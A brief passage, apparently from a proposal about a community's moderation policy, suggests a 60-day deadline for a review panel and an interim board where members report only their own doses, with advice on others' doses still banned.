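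The review also needs a deadline, say 60 days. If the panel misses the deadline, members could report their own doses on one labelled board until it decides, but advice about anyone else's dose would still be forbidden. The operators would then gain nothing by delaying.
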